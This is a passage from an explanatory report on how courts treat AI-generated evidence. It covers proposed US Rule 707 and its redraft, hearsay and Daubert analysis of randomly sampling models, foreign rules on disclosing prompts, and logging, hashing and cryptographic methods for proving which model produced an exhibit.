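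Five witnesses testified at the first hearing, on 15 January 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) described lawyers as sceptical. The second hearing, two weeks later, brought the most extensive opposition so far, but Overley (2026) thought the criticism was constructive enough to improve the rule's chances, in *Attacks Haven't Killed Judiciary's AI Rule, May Strengthen It*. The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

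Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, since machines also generate faxes and emails. Others found the exemption for simple instruments too vague. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) raised a more serious objection. It applauded the rule's goals but argued that the text would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. This fear is reasonable, because parties who read a rule on how to get AI output admitted without an expert will learn that they don't have to call one.

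### The redraft of May 2026

Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, prepared three new versions of proposed Rule 707 for its meeting on 7 May 2026. One required an expert to show the judge that the output was reliable, and another also required an expert at trial. Members preferred a middle version, under which a party would ordinarily need an expert to get the output admitted, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The full text of that version is in the committee chair's report (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

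| | Text of August 2025 | Redraft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert | The product of "artificial intelligence" offered without an expert |
| Test | Refers to the four requirements of Rule 702 | Writes out the same four requirements |
| Expert | Not required | Ordinarily required to satisfy the judge |
| Notice to the other side | None in the rule | Required before the judge can admit the evidence |
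| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that a judge can accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps |

The exception to the expert requirement is narrow. The committee's explanatory note gives the example of convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate.

The expert has to satisfy only the judge. Once the judge has admitted the output, the party could present it to the jury without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who advised the committee, read the draft as letting the expert submit a written statement even to the judge, in which case jurors might see a printout that nobody in the courtroom could explain.

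The committee's note acknowledges this problem and recommends that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. It also suggests that an opponent could challenge the output with "prior inconsistencies", much as Rule 806 lets a party attack the credibility of an absent speaker. With a language model, the obvious inconsistency is a different answer to the same prompt. If the hotel's exhibit marks an invoice as inflated but eight of ten reruns mark it as honest, the builder could show the jury the reruns. The builder would need the prompt and a working copy of the model to produce them.

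The redraft would require a party to give reasonable notice that it means to offer the evidence, so that the other side has "a fair opportunity to meet it". It sets no number of days and does not require the party to hand over prompts, settings or logs with the notice, so access to those would still depend on the ordinary rules of discovery. Roth also wanted an exception for good cause, because defendants may not know before trial that they will need an expert.

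The new definition also has problems. The committee took it from a 2020 statute, which defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". If read literally, this definition includes a thermostat. The Justice Department complained that many technologies used in court combine AI with other software, and that the department's own definition of AI differs from the draft's.

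### What the system keeps and what it deletes

The redraft's note lists five matters that a judge would usually consider:

- whether the inputs are good enough, for example whether the training data represent the people in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to the case;
- what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and "whether the output can be reproduced or audited";
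- whether independent groups have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opponent have access to it;
- whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why it works, comparable to what a human expert would disclose.

The third matter comes closest in the federal draft to requiring reproduction, but the word "or" makes it easier to satisfy. A complete log could be enough even if the provider had withdrawn the model. Cybercheck would do badly on both reproduction and auditing.

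The wording does not specify who must be able to reproduce the output. An expert who gets the same answer every time on an office computer has shown that the output is repeatable, and could argue that this is enough. The builder would reply that reproduction is useful only if the other side can do it. The fourth matter, on access, supports the builder's reading.

None of this is binding. The five matters appear in the committee note, not in the proposed rule itself, and a committee note only guides judges even after its rule is adopted, which this one has not been. A lawyer can quote the note in a Rule 702 hearing as a list of sensible questions, but the judge can ignore it.

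### The Boston meeting

The committee agreed in May that it would have to publish the redraft for comment again before going further, but decided to hear from specialists first. It planned two panels for its next meeting, one of AI experts and one of practising lawyers, to discuss both Rule 707 and a separate draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c). PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) lists the meeting for 15 October 2026 in Boston.

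The committee's decision there is still unclear. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about the burden on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI. The official account may take a while to appear, because the committee's *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), which followed its November 2025 meeting, went into the papers for a meeting the following January.

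Even a favourable decision in Boston would not produce a rule soon. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Furman told the committee that a rule published in the summer of 2026 could take effect on 1 December 2028 at the earliest. On the same schedule, one published in 2027 would take effect in December 2029. Two successive model snapshots that each lasted 16 months, like the GPT-5 snapshot of August 2025, would be released and retired in that time.

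### Do the existing rules already cover it?

The Justice Department opposes Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee that AI evidence offered without an expert was an anticipated problem that had not yet appeared in court. She argued that judges could already require an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. The American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' organisation, also opposes the rule and calls it redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

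The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties are already offering such evidence, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, agreed and gave the example of Cellebrite, a tool that police use to copy the contents of phones. She accepted that an exact copy may need no expert. But if the police then use an AI tool to find patterns or infer relationships in that copy, the tool is doing an expert's work, and she wanted judges to test that work as they would an expert's. Roth added that a judge could currently admit the tool's output through an ordinary witness without applying Rule 702.

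The two sides disagree less about the law than it seems. A careful judge can demand an expert, as Shapiro says, but Roth is right that nothing clearly requires a judge to do so. Defendants cannot choose their judge and may get a careless one, so a power to demand an expert protects them less than a duty would. Shapiro's doubt about how often the problem arises is still fair. Mosher testified in both trials that ended in Cybercheck convictions, so neither is an example of it.

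Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a group that represents corporations and defence lawyers, proposed revisions to the published text. Its general counsel, Alex Dahl, testified along with Robert Levy and Thomas Allman (LCJ's *Judiciary AI Rule Draws Fire as Judges Get Deepfakes Survey*). Before the Boston meeting, the group wanted the committee to consider whether the two AI rules were needed and, if so, how to keep them workable for litigants and companies (LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*).

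Some critics wanted standards written for machines. In a statement in the January testimony packet of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), one critic objected that readers should not have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into the language of models and algorithms. Capra answered that many parties will present AI output through an expert, and that their evidence would then have to meet Rule 702 for the expert and a different standard for the machine.

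### Bellin's hearsay proposal

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would close the gap differently. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of his forthcoming *Harvard Law Review* article. Bellin thinks the existing rules work when an expert uses AI, but he worries that no rule squarely stops a victim or a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

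If a neighbour had told the officer the same thing, the defence would object that it was hearsay. Courts generally do not let a witness repeat what another person said outside court as proof that it is true, because the other side cannot cross-examine that person. The rule applies only to statements by people, but Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Judges could still admit some of them, as they admit some human hearsay.

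The committee had thought hearsay law was a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. That is a weak reason to reject Bellin's idea, because hearsay law usually excludes a person's statement when that person is unavailable for cross-examination, and it could exclude a machine's output too.

His proposal would also be easier to use in practice, because a hearsay objection takes one word and every trial lawyer knows how to make it, while a *Daubert* challenge takes preparation and often an expert. Neither would help if the lawyer failed to object, as Black's did.

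The proposal is less helpful once a party argues for an exception. One existing exception, Rule 807, admits a statement that has "sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness". A judge deciding whether a model's answer has them would need to know how often the model is wrong and what records exist. The same questions arise under Rule 702.

Bellin writes in the abstract that the federal proposal "did not survive its public comment period". That is true of the published text, but in May the committee kept the redraft under study. Solum posted the abstract on the day of the Boston meeting, so it is not evidence of what happened there.

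### The Daubert factors and a model that samples at random

Rule 707 would use the same four requirements as Rule 702, so federal judges will often turn to the five *Daubert* factors whether or not the new rule is adopted. The earlier example of the hotel's claim against a builder shows how these factors apply to a model that samples its tokens at random. The hotel's expert gave 200 invoices to a language model, which marked 41 as inflated.

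Can anyone test the technique, and has anyone done so? Random sampling does not prevent the test described earlier, which runs the model on similar invoices that a person has already checked. One run is not enough, because the test must also measure how much the answers change between runs. If the model is hosted, the expert must also show that the version tested is the one used on the hotel's invoices.

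Peer review and publication help less than they would for a laboratory method, because the particular combination of model, prompt and task needs review.

A random method has an error rate like any other. Suppose the expert tests the model on 300 honest invoices and it wrongly marks nine. The estimated rate of false marks is 3%, with a 95% range of about 1.4% to 5.6%. If all 200 of the hotel's invoices were honest, the model would mark about six on average, or 11 at the top of the range. It marked 41, so the conclusion that the builder overcharged many times could still hold, although the exact list changes from run to run. These figures would not prove that any particular invoice was inflated.

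Most chatbot evidence fails on the factor concerning standards that control how the expert uses the technique. A DNA laboratory has written procedures, but someone typing into a chat window usually has none. A random model makes this worse, because a user who dislikes one answer can ask again. An expert can fix this by specifying the wording, model version, settings, number of runs and method of combining the answers in a written protocol before the first run. The error rate applies only to that protocol, so the 3% rate doesn't apply if the expert tested the word "inflated" and then used "above market price".

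General acceptance depends on the task and on whom the court asks. Accountants may accept a language model for the initial sorting of invoices but reject its output as proof of overcharging.

Even if a model passes on all five factors, the expert's opinion must still meet the last requirement of Rule 702, that it reflects a reliable application of the method to the facts. The tests on known invoices show how the protocol performs, but the builder needs a log to show that the expert followed it in this case.

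### Is output unreliable if nobody can reproduce it?

An opponent who gets a different answer on a rerun may ask the judge to exclude the original. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Rule 702 admits expert evidence only if it is the product of a reliable method.
2. A method is reliable only if it gives the same result whenever someone repeats it on the same input.
3. A language model that samples at random does not do this.
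4. The model's output is therefore inadmissible.

The first step is correct. The third is true of most chatbots, though an expert can avoid it by running a downloaded model in a deterministic mode. The argument depends on the second step, which is not true in general. Most courts have admitted results from STRmix and TrueAllele even though repeated runs give different results.

Two hypothetical models illustrate the difference between reliability and repeatability. Each labels 200 invoices as honest or inflated. The Steady model makes the same mistakes on every run. The Variable model has an independent 5% chance of mislabeling each invoice on each run.

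| | Steady model | Variable model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in one run, on average | 40 (20%) | 10 (5%) |
| Labels that differ between two runs, on average | 0 | 19 (9.5%) |
| Wrong labels after taking the majority of three runs, on average | 40 (20%) | 1.5 (0.7%) |

The Variable model fails the second step of the argument but is four times as accurate as the Steady model. Repeating the run and taking the majority answer removes most of the Variable model's mistakes, but does not reduce the Steady model's.

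Disagreement between runs is still evidence about error. If two runs give different answers to a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, one of them must be wrong. The average error rate is therefore at least half the rate of disagreement:

error rate ≥ disagreement rate / 2

If two runs of the hotel's model disagree on 30% of the invoices, the model must be wrong at least 15% of the time on average. An opponent who can run the model can establish this without knowing which invoices are honest. A low rate of disagreement does not establish a low error rate, as the Steady model shows.

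The second step would be better if it treated a method as unreliable when its results vary enough to change the conclusion. A damages figure that varies by 0.3% between runs would pass, but a model that favours a different party on every other run would fail, whatever other evidence its owner offers.

Relying on a validated error rate also has limits, because an average can hide a higher error rate on the items in dispute. If a model is wrong on 1% of clear invoices and 40% of ambiguous ones, and one invoice in ten is ambiguous, its overall error rate is about 5%. The parties to a lawsuit will mostly be arguing about the ambiguous ones. Under the redraft's note, judges would therefore consider whether the validation took place in circumstances similar to those of the case.

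Some questions have no established correct answer to check a model against. For example, nobody can calculate how often a model is wrong about the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained" without first deciding what the phrase means. A survey of ordinary speakers can serve as a substitute. Without a survey, stability across runs and wordings is almost the only thing left to measure, so a failure to reproduce the answer should carry more weight.

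The opponent can also make a separate fairness argument, because even an accurate method can be wrong in a particular case. An opponent who has the log, a working model and some known cases can look for such a mistake without reproducing the original text.

The redraft's note comes close to allowing validation to stand in for explanation. Under the note, judges would "in most cases" exclude the output of a process that nobody can explain. But the party offering it could overcome the objection if an expert showed how the developer trained the system and if studies established a low error rate.

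### Ontario's choice between the prompt and the evidence

Ontario's draft deals directly with prompts. The province's Civil Rules Committee consulted lawyers in 2025, then sent the attorney general what its chair, Justice Peter Lauwers, calls a "seriously amended set of rules". Lauwers expected revised text in November 2026 (Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*). He summarizes the draft as follows.

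If a party acknowledges that AI produced some of its evidence, the court may require it to identify the system, the training data, the inputs and the prompts, and to support the output's validity and reliability. Two kinds of bias are priorities: discrimination of the sort that Ontario's Human Rights Code prohibits, and "sampling bias", which here means unrepresentative data, not the random choice of tokens. If a party does not acknowledge that AI produced an item and the court discovers it, as with a deepfake, the court will presume the item inadmissible.

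The wording of a prompt can materially change a model's answer. Lauwers gives the example of asking a model to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues, or to compare the worker's *lack* of productivity. But prompts can also reveal a party's strategy, and solicitor-client privilege arguably protects them, so the draft gives the other side no automatic right to see them. A party need not disclose its prompts, but Lauwers warns that "if you don't, we may not admit the evidence".

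The Ontario draft handles this better than *Tremblay*, which let the plaintiffs use their successful tests and keep the rest private. Under the draft, a party that wants to keep its prompt secret may have to give up using the output as evidence. The opponent then does not have to answer evidence based on a prompt it cannot see.

The word "may" is the weak point, because it would let a judge admit the output without the prompt if other proof seemed convincing. The opponent would then have to contest it without seeing the prompt. A party could also disclose one neutral prompt and omit the 20 it tried first. Ontario is considering a wider reform that would require parties to produce the documents they rely on and those they know the other side would need. Parties are likely to dispute whether rejected prompts fall into the second group.

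### Records that New South Wales requires of experts

Practice Note SC Gen 23 of the Supreme Court of New South Wales took effect on 3 February 2025 and is much stricter with experts. An expert may not use generative AI to draft or prepare any part of a report without the court's permission. An application for permission must identify the program and version, the proposed use and its expected benefit, and the documents the expert is likely to submit to the program.

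If the court agrees, the expert must disclose which parts of the report relied on the program's output. The expert must also keep records of how the program was used and set this out in an annexure. The practice note gives the examples of prompts, default values and any variables the expert set. For a language model, these would include the temperature and the seed.

| | Redraft of Rule 707 | Ontario draft | New South Wales practice note |
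|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Under study | Draft | In force since February 2025 |
| Evidence covered | AI output offered without an expert | Evidence that a party acknowledges AI helped to produce | Expert reports prepared with generative AI |
| Prompts | Not mentioned in the rule | A party may withhold them and risk exclusion | The expert must record them and attach them to the report |
| When the party must act | In time for the other side to respond | When the judge asks | Before the expert uses the program |

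The main advantage of the New South Wales approach is that experts have to ask permission before they use AI, so they know from the beginning that their prompts will go into the report. In the Shell case, the judge's order to produce prompts came about a year after the work, when the expert's team had no complete log. Autenrieth would have found it hard to attach a request to show that 3M was "0% at fault" to a report.

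Experts whose use of AI is harmless must also apply, and some may be tempted to say nothing. It is also less clear whether the rule would cover a filter like the one Oreskes's team used. CLF insisted that the model generated nothing in her report, and an expert in Sydney could argue that choosing documents to read is not part of preparing the report's content.

The practice note's examples of what to record leave out the model's answers and the number of attempts, so an expert could record every listed item and still report only the most helpful of ten runs.

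## Version pinning, logging and proof of what was run

The New South Wales practice note requires experts to record their prompts and settings, but an opponent who wants to test a run needs more than that, and how much more depends on the kind of test. The table sets out five levels of record, from the least to the most demanding. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download.

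| What the expert or provider supplies | What the opponent can do with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A full log | Read what the expert asked, how many times, and what came back | A few lines of code and some storage |
| A dated snapshot with all settings | Put new questions to nearly the same model | Very little, but access ends when the provider retires the snapshot |
| An open-weight model with published hashes and deterministic software | Get the same text back, then change anything | Slower runs and a narrower choice of models |
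| Escrow of a closed model, or supervised access to it | Test the model itself, even after its retirement | The developer's consent or a court order, and old software to maintain |
| Technical proof that a stated model gave a stated answer | Rule out a swapped model without seeing its weights | Roughly 40 to 90 times the computing, at present |

Version pinning, which means fixing and recording the exact model version and settings, starts at the second level. The levels are not strictly ordered. A proof confirms one answer but, unlike a snapshot, does not let the opponent try another wording. Nothing further down the table makes up for a missing log, because only a log can show how many attempts the expert made.

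### Hashes and time stamps

Whoever keeps a log can edit it. A cryptographic hash, a short code that a program computes from a file, makes later edits detectable. The most common method, SHA-256, produces a hash usually written as 64 letters and digits, whether the file is a one-word prompt or a model of several hundred gigabytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

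An expert can send the other side the hash of a log on the day of the run and the log itself a year later. If the hash still matches, nobody has changed the log in between. In the United States, Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14) already lets a party authenticate copied data with a certificate from a qualified person, who will usually have compared the hashes of the original and the copy.

A hash carries no date, so the expert also needs a time stamp from someone else:

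1. The expert's program sends the hash, but not the log, to a time-stamping service.
2. The service adds the date and time and signs the result with a secret key.
3. Anyone can check the signature with the service's public key.

The timestamp proves only that the log existed by that time. An expert could write a false log and have it stamped.

Deleting a single entry is harder if each entry's hash also covers the previous hash:

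h_n = H(entry_n, h_(n−1))

Removing entry 7 changes every later hash. The owner of the log could recompute them all, so the expert should get the latest hash stamped regularly, perhaps every evening. If someone later deleted an entry covered by a stamp, the recomputed hashes would not match the stamped ones.

None of this detects a run that was never logged. An expert might try 20 prompts on a private account and log only the twenty-first. With a hosted model, the provider's bill is a useful check, because providers usually charge developers by the token, but a downloaded model produces no such bill. If the log holds 400,000 tokens and the bill shows 8 million, the opponent can ask the witness to explain the difference.

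### The record of one run

Suppose that the hotel's expert ran a downloaded model on the 200 invoices. With invented entries, a full record of the run might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Dispute that it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Run number | 4 of 4, with runs 1 to 3 in the same log | Did the expert report only the most helpful run? |
| Time and operator | 15 June 2026, 10:02 to 10:19, the expert's assistant | Did the run come before the report, and whom can the builder question? |
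| Model | Qwen3-32B in BF16, with a hash for each file | Is the builder testing the same model? |
| Software and chip | Program name and version, deterministic mode on, one Nvidia H200 | Could rounding explain a different answer? |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0, 50 likeliest tokens only, a seed chosen by the builder's lawyer | Did the expert try seeds until one suited the hotel? |
| Instructions | Full text, including the system prompt | Did the wording favour the hotel? |
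| Documents | The invoices in order, with hashes of each scan and of the text that the software read from it | Did the model receive the price that is on the paper? |
| Raw answers | Every answer in full, with the probability of its label | Which labels were close calls? |
| Conversion rule | The first word is the label, and the program sets aside any answer that starts differently | What happened to hedged answers? |
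| Failures | Invoices 88 and 131 timed out, and the program sent them again | Did someone repeat only the unwelcome answers? |
| Changes by hand | None | Which labels are the expert's own? |
| Result | 41 inflated, 159 honest | Does the log match the report? |
| Seal | Hash of everything above, with a time stamp of 10:21 | Has anyone edited the record since? |

The documents field is easy to overlook. If the scanning software reads $1,480 as $14,800, the model will mark the invoice as inflated, and an exact rerun will repeat the mistake. Comparing the scan with the saved text reveals the error in seconds.

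An expert who is free to choose the seed could try 1,000 seeds and report only the one that marks the most invoices. Replaying that run would give the same result and wouldn't reveal the other 999 attempts. Letting the other side pick the seed in advance prevents this kind of selection.

Storage is hardly an obstacle. At about 2,000 tokens per invoice, including the instructions and the answer, the text of the whole run would take up less than 2 megabytes.

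### What an agent adds

An agent is a program that lets a model choose actions, such as searching the web or opening a file, and feeds the results back to it. Hydari and Iqbal treat this as a loop. The agent's state S (its goal, the conversation so far, its memory, its tools and the outside world) leads to an output Y, then an action A, an observation O and a new state:

S_r → Y_r → A_r → O_r → S_(r+1)

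Suppose that the hotel's expert had asked an agent to find overcharging. It might work like this:

1. It loads a note saved during an earlier job, which mentions that the client suspects the builder of padding labour hours.
2. It searches the web for local plumbing rates.
3. It tries a trade association's page, gets no reply within the time limit, and opens a contractor's blog instead.
4. It takes the blog's figure of $95 an hour as the market rate.
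5. It marks every invoice above that rate.

On another day, the association's page loads and gives a rate of $120, so half of the marks disappear. Neither random sampling nor a new model caused the change. A log of only the request and the final list would not show the cause. The expert would also have to save the memory note, the list of tools, the search results, the page as it appeared at the time, the failed attempt and the time limit.

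The log should also record the order of the steps. The model computes each step from text that includes what the agent has already read, so an agent that has just read ten padded invoices may be more likely to mark the eleventh as padded.

Replaying saved tool results works only while the agent makes the same requests. If the builder changes the instruction from "find overcharging" to "check these invoices", the agent may request a page that nobody saved. The builder's best option is then to run both wordings on the live web on the same day and compare the results, which separates the effect of the wording from most of the effect of changed pages.

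### Draft One and California's SB 524

Axon, a maker of police body cameras, sells a tool called Draft One that uses a version of ChatGPT to draft police reports. An officer uploads the audio from a camera, then edits the draft and exports it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, investigated the tool through public-records requests and reported in July 2025 that Draft One kept no copy of the draft. The police kept the final report, but without a log of the original draft, nobody could tell afterwards which sentences came from the model and which from the officer.

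EFF concluded that neither a police chief nor an outside researcher had any "meaningful way to audit" the tool's use. Axon promoted an audit log as its main transparency measure, but EFF found that the examples it obtained revealed little. If an officer generated several drafts from the same recording, nobody could check whether the model had interpreted the audio differently each time.

Axon responded in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* (2025) that Draft One follows longstanding police practice, where "only the final, approved report is saved and discoverable". It added that an officer must edit, review and approve every report. According to EFF, an Axon product manager had said more bluntly that the aim was to avoid "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

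Axon's comparison is partly fair. Officers have always thrown away rough notes, and the defence can usually compare the report with the recording, which Cybercheck's targets could not do. But an officer's first draft comes from memory, while Draft One works only from a transcript of the audio. A line saying that a silent suspect reached for his waistband would be a guess if the model generated it, but an officer who added it may have seen it happen. Without the draft, a defence lawyer has only the officer's word on who wrote the line. Keeping the draft would have taken very little storage compared with the video.

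Prosecutors in King County, Washington, avoided the problem by refusing to accept police narratives written with AI assistance. In a memo quoted by EFF, they said they might reconsider as the tools improve.

California regulates police records of AI use through Senate Bill 524, in force since 1 January 2026. A police report written wholly or partly with AI must disclose this and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm having reviewed it. The police must keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report. They must also keep an audit trail that identifies at least the person who used the AI and any footage the report was based on.

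A defence lawyer in California can therefore compare the two texts and ask the officer about every change. The law does not require a record of the model's version, hidden instructions or settings, so the lawyer cannot easily find out whether the same audio would produce the same draft again. Lawyers may also argue about which draft counts as the "first draft" when an officer has generated several.

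### The EU's logging duties

The European Union's AI Act has broader logging rules, but only for uses it classes as high-risk. These include AI that helps police assess the reliability of evidence and AI that helps judges research facts and law. They do not include an expert's use of AI to sort invoices for a private party.

- **Article 12** requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events are those that help to identify risks and monitor the system. The article does not spell out prompts or answers, although for remote biometric identification it does require the input that led to a match.
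- **Article 19** requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- **Article 26** puts the same minimum on the organisation that uses the system.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

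The EU AI Act gives regulators access to the logs, and gives some people affected by a high-risk system's output a right to an explanation, but it gives neither side in a lawsuit a right to the logs. A litigant has to seek them under national rules on evidence, and quickly. Shell's lawyers were still arguing over prompts a year after Oreskes's team had written them. By then, a European company could lawfully have deleted logs it had to keep for only six months.

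The EU's new directive on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, may help some claimants more. It covers software, and it lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence to an injured person with a plausible claim. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

### Downloaded models and closed ones

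With an open-weight model, the opponent can download the files, check that their hashes match the expert's, and run them in deterministic mode. This identifies the model, but as Hatta (2026) points out in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, published weights alone do not let anyone confirm that they came from the training the developer describes. The weights depend on the training code and data, the order of random numbers, the software and the chips. Hatta wants AI developers to adopt "reproducible builds", a free-software practice that lets anyone produce an identical program from the same source. Even the strictest current openness standard, which requires 17 components, does not guarantee that a model can be reproduced in this way.

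This gap matters to the builder only if the hotel relies on a claim about the model's training, for example that it covered a fair range of invoices. The builder can still test the model on invoices whose status is known.

Closed models are harder to examine. Hatta notes that nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it, so an inspection room like the one Cybergenetics offered to Corey Pickett's expert would be almost useless. The opponent needs to send prompts and receive answers. A neutral escrow holder would need the serving software, hidden instructions and filters as well as the weights, and would run each side's prompts without showing them to the other. Supervised access is cheaper because the developer keeps the model and answers the prompts under a court order, but the opponent then has to trust the developer to run the right model.

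### Checking an answer despite rounding noise

Exact comparison is a poor test of whether a stated model wrote an exhibit, because rounding alone can change a token. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe a check that allows for this. It relies on a common method of sampling, in which the program adds a random number g_i, generated from the seed, to each token's score and picks the highest total:

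total_i = s_i + T × g_i

The random numbers follow a distribution that makes each token come up with exactly the probability that the temperature formula gives it. The check works as follows:

1. The checker feeds the prompt and the finished answer into a trusted copy of the model, which scores every position in one pass. This is often three to five times as fast as writing the answer.
2. The checker recreates the random numbers from the seed.
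3. At each position, the checker subtracts the total of the token in the exhibit from the highest total. If the copy would have picked the same token, the difference is zero.
4. The checker caps very large differences, averages them all, and compares the average with those from honest runs on various machines.

In the signature example, "genuine" scores 2.0 and "forged" scores 1.5. If the seed produces random numbers of 0.30 and 0.79 at temperature 1, adding them to the scores gives totals of 2.30 and 2.29, so the copy picks "genuine". If the exhibit reads "forged", rounding could explain the mismatch because the totals differ by only 0.01. If the random numbers are 1.20 and 0.10 instead, the totals differ by 1.60, and rounding is not a plausible explanation.

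When the provider and checker used the same seed, more than 98% of their tokens matched. The table shows how often the method caught four faults in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested, with false alarms below 1%. These figures are average detection rates on the standard scale, converted from the areas under a curve that Karvonen and colleagues report.

| Fault | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
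|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weights reduced to 4 bits | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Stored calculations reduced to 8 bits | 18% | 44% | 100% |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A one-page exhibit is therefore long enough to expose a heavily compressed model but not a subtler change. The temperature result comes from comparisons across different types of chip. When the checker used the same chip and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to reveal even the temperature fault. A list of one-word labels would probably be weaker evidence than prose of the same length, because almost any version of the model will produce the same label when the choice is obvious.

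The false-alarm rate also depends on which runs count as honest. One legitimate set-up, which ran the same model with a different program, deviated about as much as the 8-bit fault, and Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. An expert who had used that program could be falsely accused. A high score shows that the set-up differed, but someone still has to find the cause. In a test of five public services offering a small Llama model, two of the three that deviated most used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of their deviation.

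The checker needs the model's weights and, above temperature zero, the seed, so outsiders cannot use the method on a closed model. A related technique compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations and can detect 4-bit weights from just two tokens. Its serious weakness as evidence is that matching records show only that the model processed a text, not that it wrote it. Someone could write a text by hand, run it through the model and save records that match perfectly.

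### Cryptographic proof

A cryptographic proof lets someone confirm the result of a calculation without repeating it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced one such system, FlashProve. The provider first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights without revealing them, and can then prove that a given answer came from that model. In court, this could establish which closed model produced an exhibit without exposing trade secrets.

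*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that proving an answer from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as serving it normally. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was about 19 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check.

For models that anyone can download, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system that needs 41 to 50 times the computing of an ordinary run. It proved a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. If each of the hotel's 200 invoices needed a request of that size, the proofs would cost $12.80, much less than an expert's hourly fee. They would take about five hours on one chip and fill about 26 gigabytes.

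Both systems prove answers only from a whole-number version of the model, which avoids the rounding problem but differs somewhat from the original. Sable's version has the same most likely token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. An expert who wants a provable answer has to use the whole-number version from the start, because an answer from the original cannot be proved afterwards.

The proofs also differ in how much of an answer they cover. Sable's covers every token, the sampling and where the answer stopped. Solberg notes that FlashProve by default checks one token, does not check sampling, and accepts a truncated answer as complete, even though the missing text could contain an important qualification.

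*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove what an ordinary commercial server ran, including its rounding, by checking random samples of the computation. At the default settings, a run can pass even if just under half of its tokens break the stated sampling rule. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the tokens makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. The method suits a customer who suspects a provider of substituting a cheaper model, but it is little help to a litigant who disputes one sentence. As Song makes clear, the proof does not establish that what an agent's tools returned was true, so it could be valid even if the answer relied on a false web page.

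Song rejects the simpler solution of having the provider sign a receipt for each answer, because the receipt would be a statement by the party under suspicion. In most of the disputes covered here, though, the other side suspects the expert, not the provider. For example, OpenAI had no stake in the dispute over the explosion at Watson Grinding. A signed receipt with the model version, the time, and hashes of the prompt and answer would cost almost nothing and would stop an expert from editing either text undetected. It would not be enough in a copyright suit against the provider.

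### Confidential material in the log

The log of a document review contains the documents, which may include medical records or trade secrets. The expert can hand over hashes of the log entries with the report, then provide the log itself later under a court order that limits who may read it. If an entry is short, such as a name, an opponent can hash a list of likely names and look for a match. The expert can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it and revealing that number only with the log.

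Storage and privacy are much stronger objections to making providers keep everyone's conversations, as the order against OpenAI showed, than to making an expert keep a log. The expert's log covers a single job, and the expert can delete it once the last appeal is over.

### Does one fixed answer hide the others?

Joshi and colleagues prefer stable proportions of answers across repeated runs to identical text. They argue that testing a model on one fixed answer per question makes it look less capable and less fragile than it is. They accept that identical text is valuable for finding bugs and for some scientific audits. A contested exhibit is much closer to an audit than to a general test of a model's abilities.

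Part of their evidence concerns failures that appear when someone rewords the question. Deterministic software does not hide those, since an opponent can reword the question there too. Their warning is more important for an expert who runs a model once at temperature zero. Suppose that the model is certain about 21 inflated invoices, gives another 20 a 55% probability of being inflated, and is certain that the rest are honest. At temperature zero it marks all 41 every time. At temperature 1 it marks 32 on average, and the chance of getting all 41 is

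0.55^20 ≈ 0.0000064

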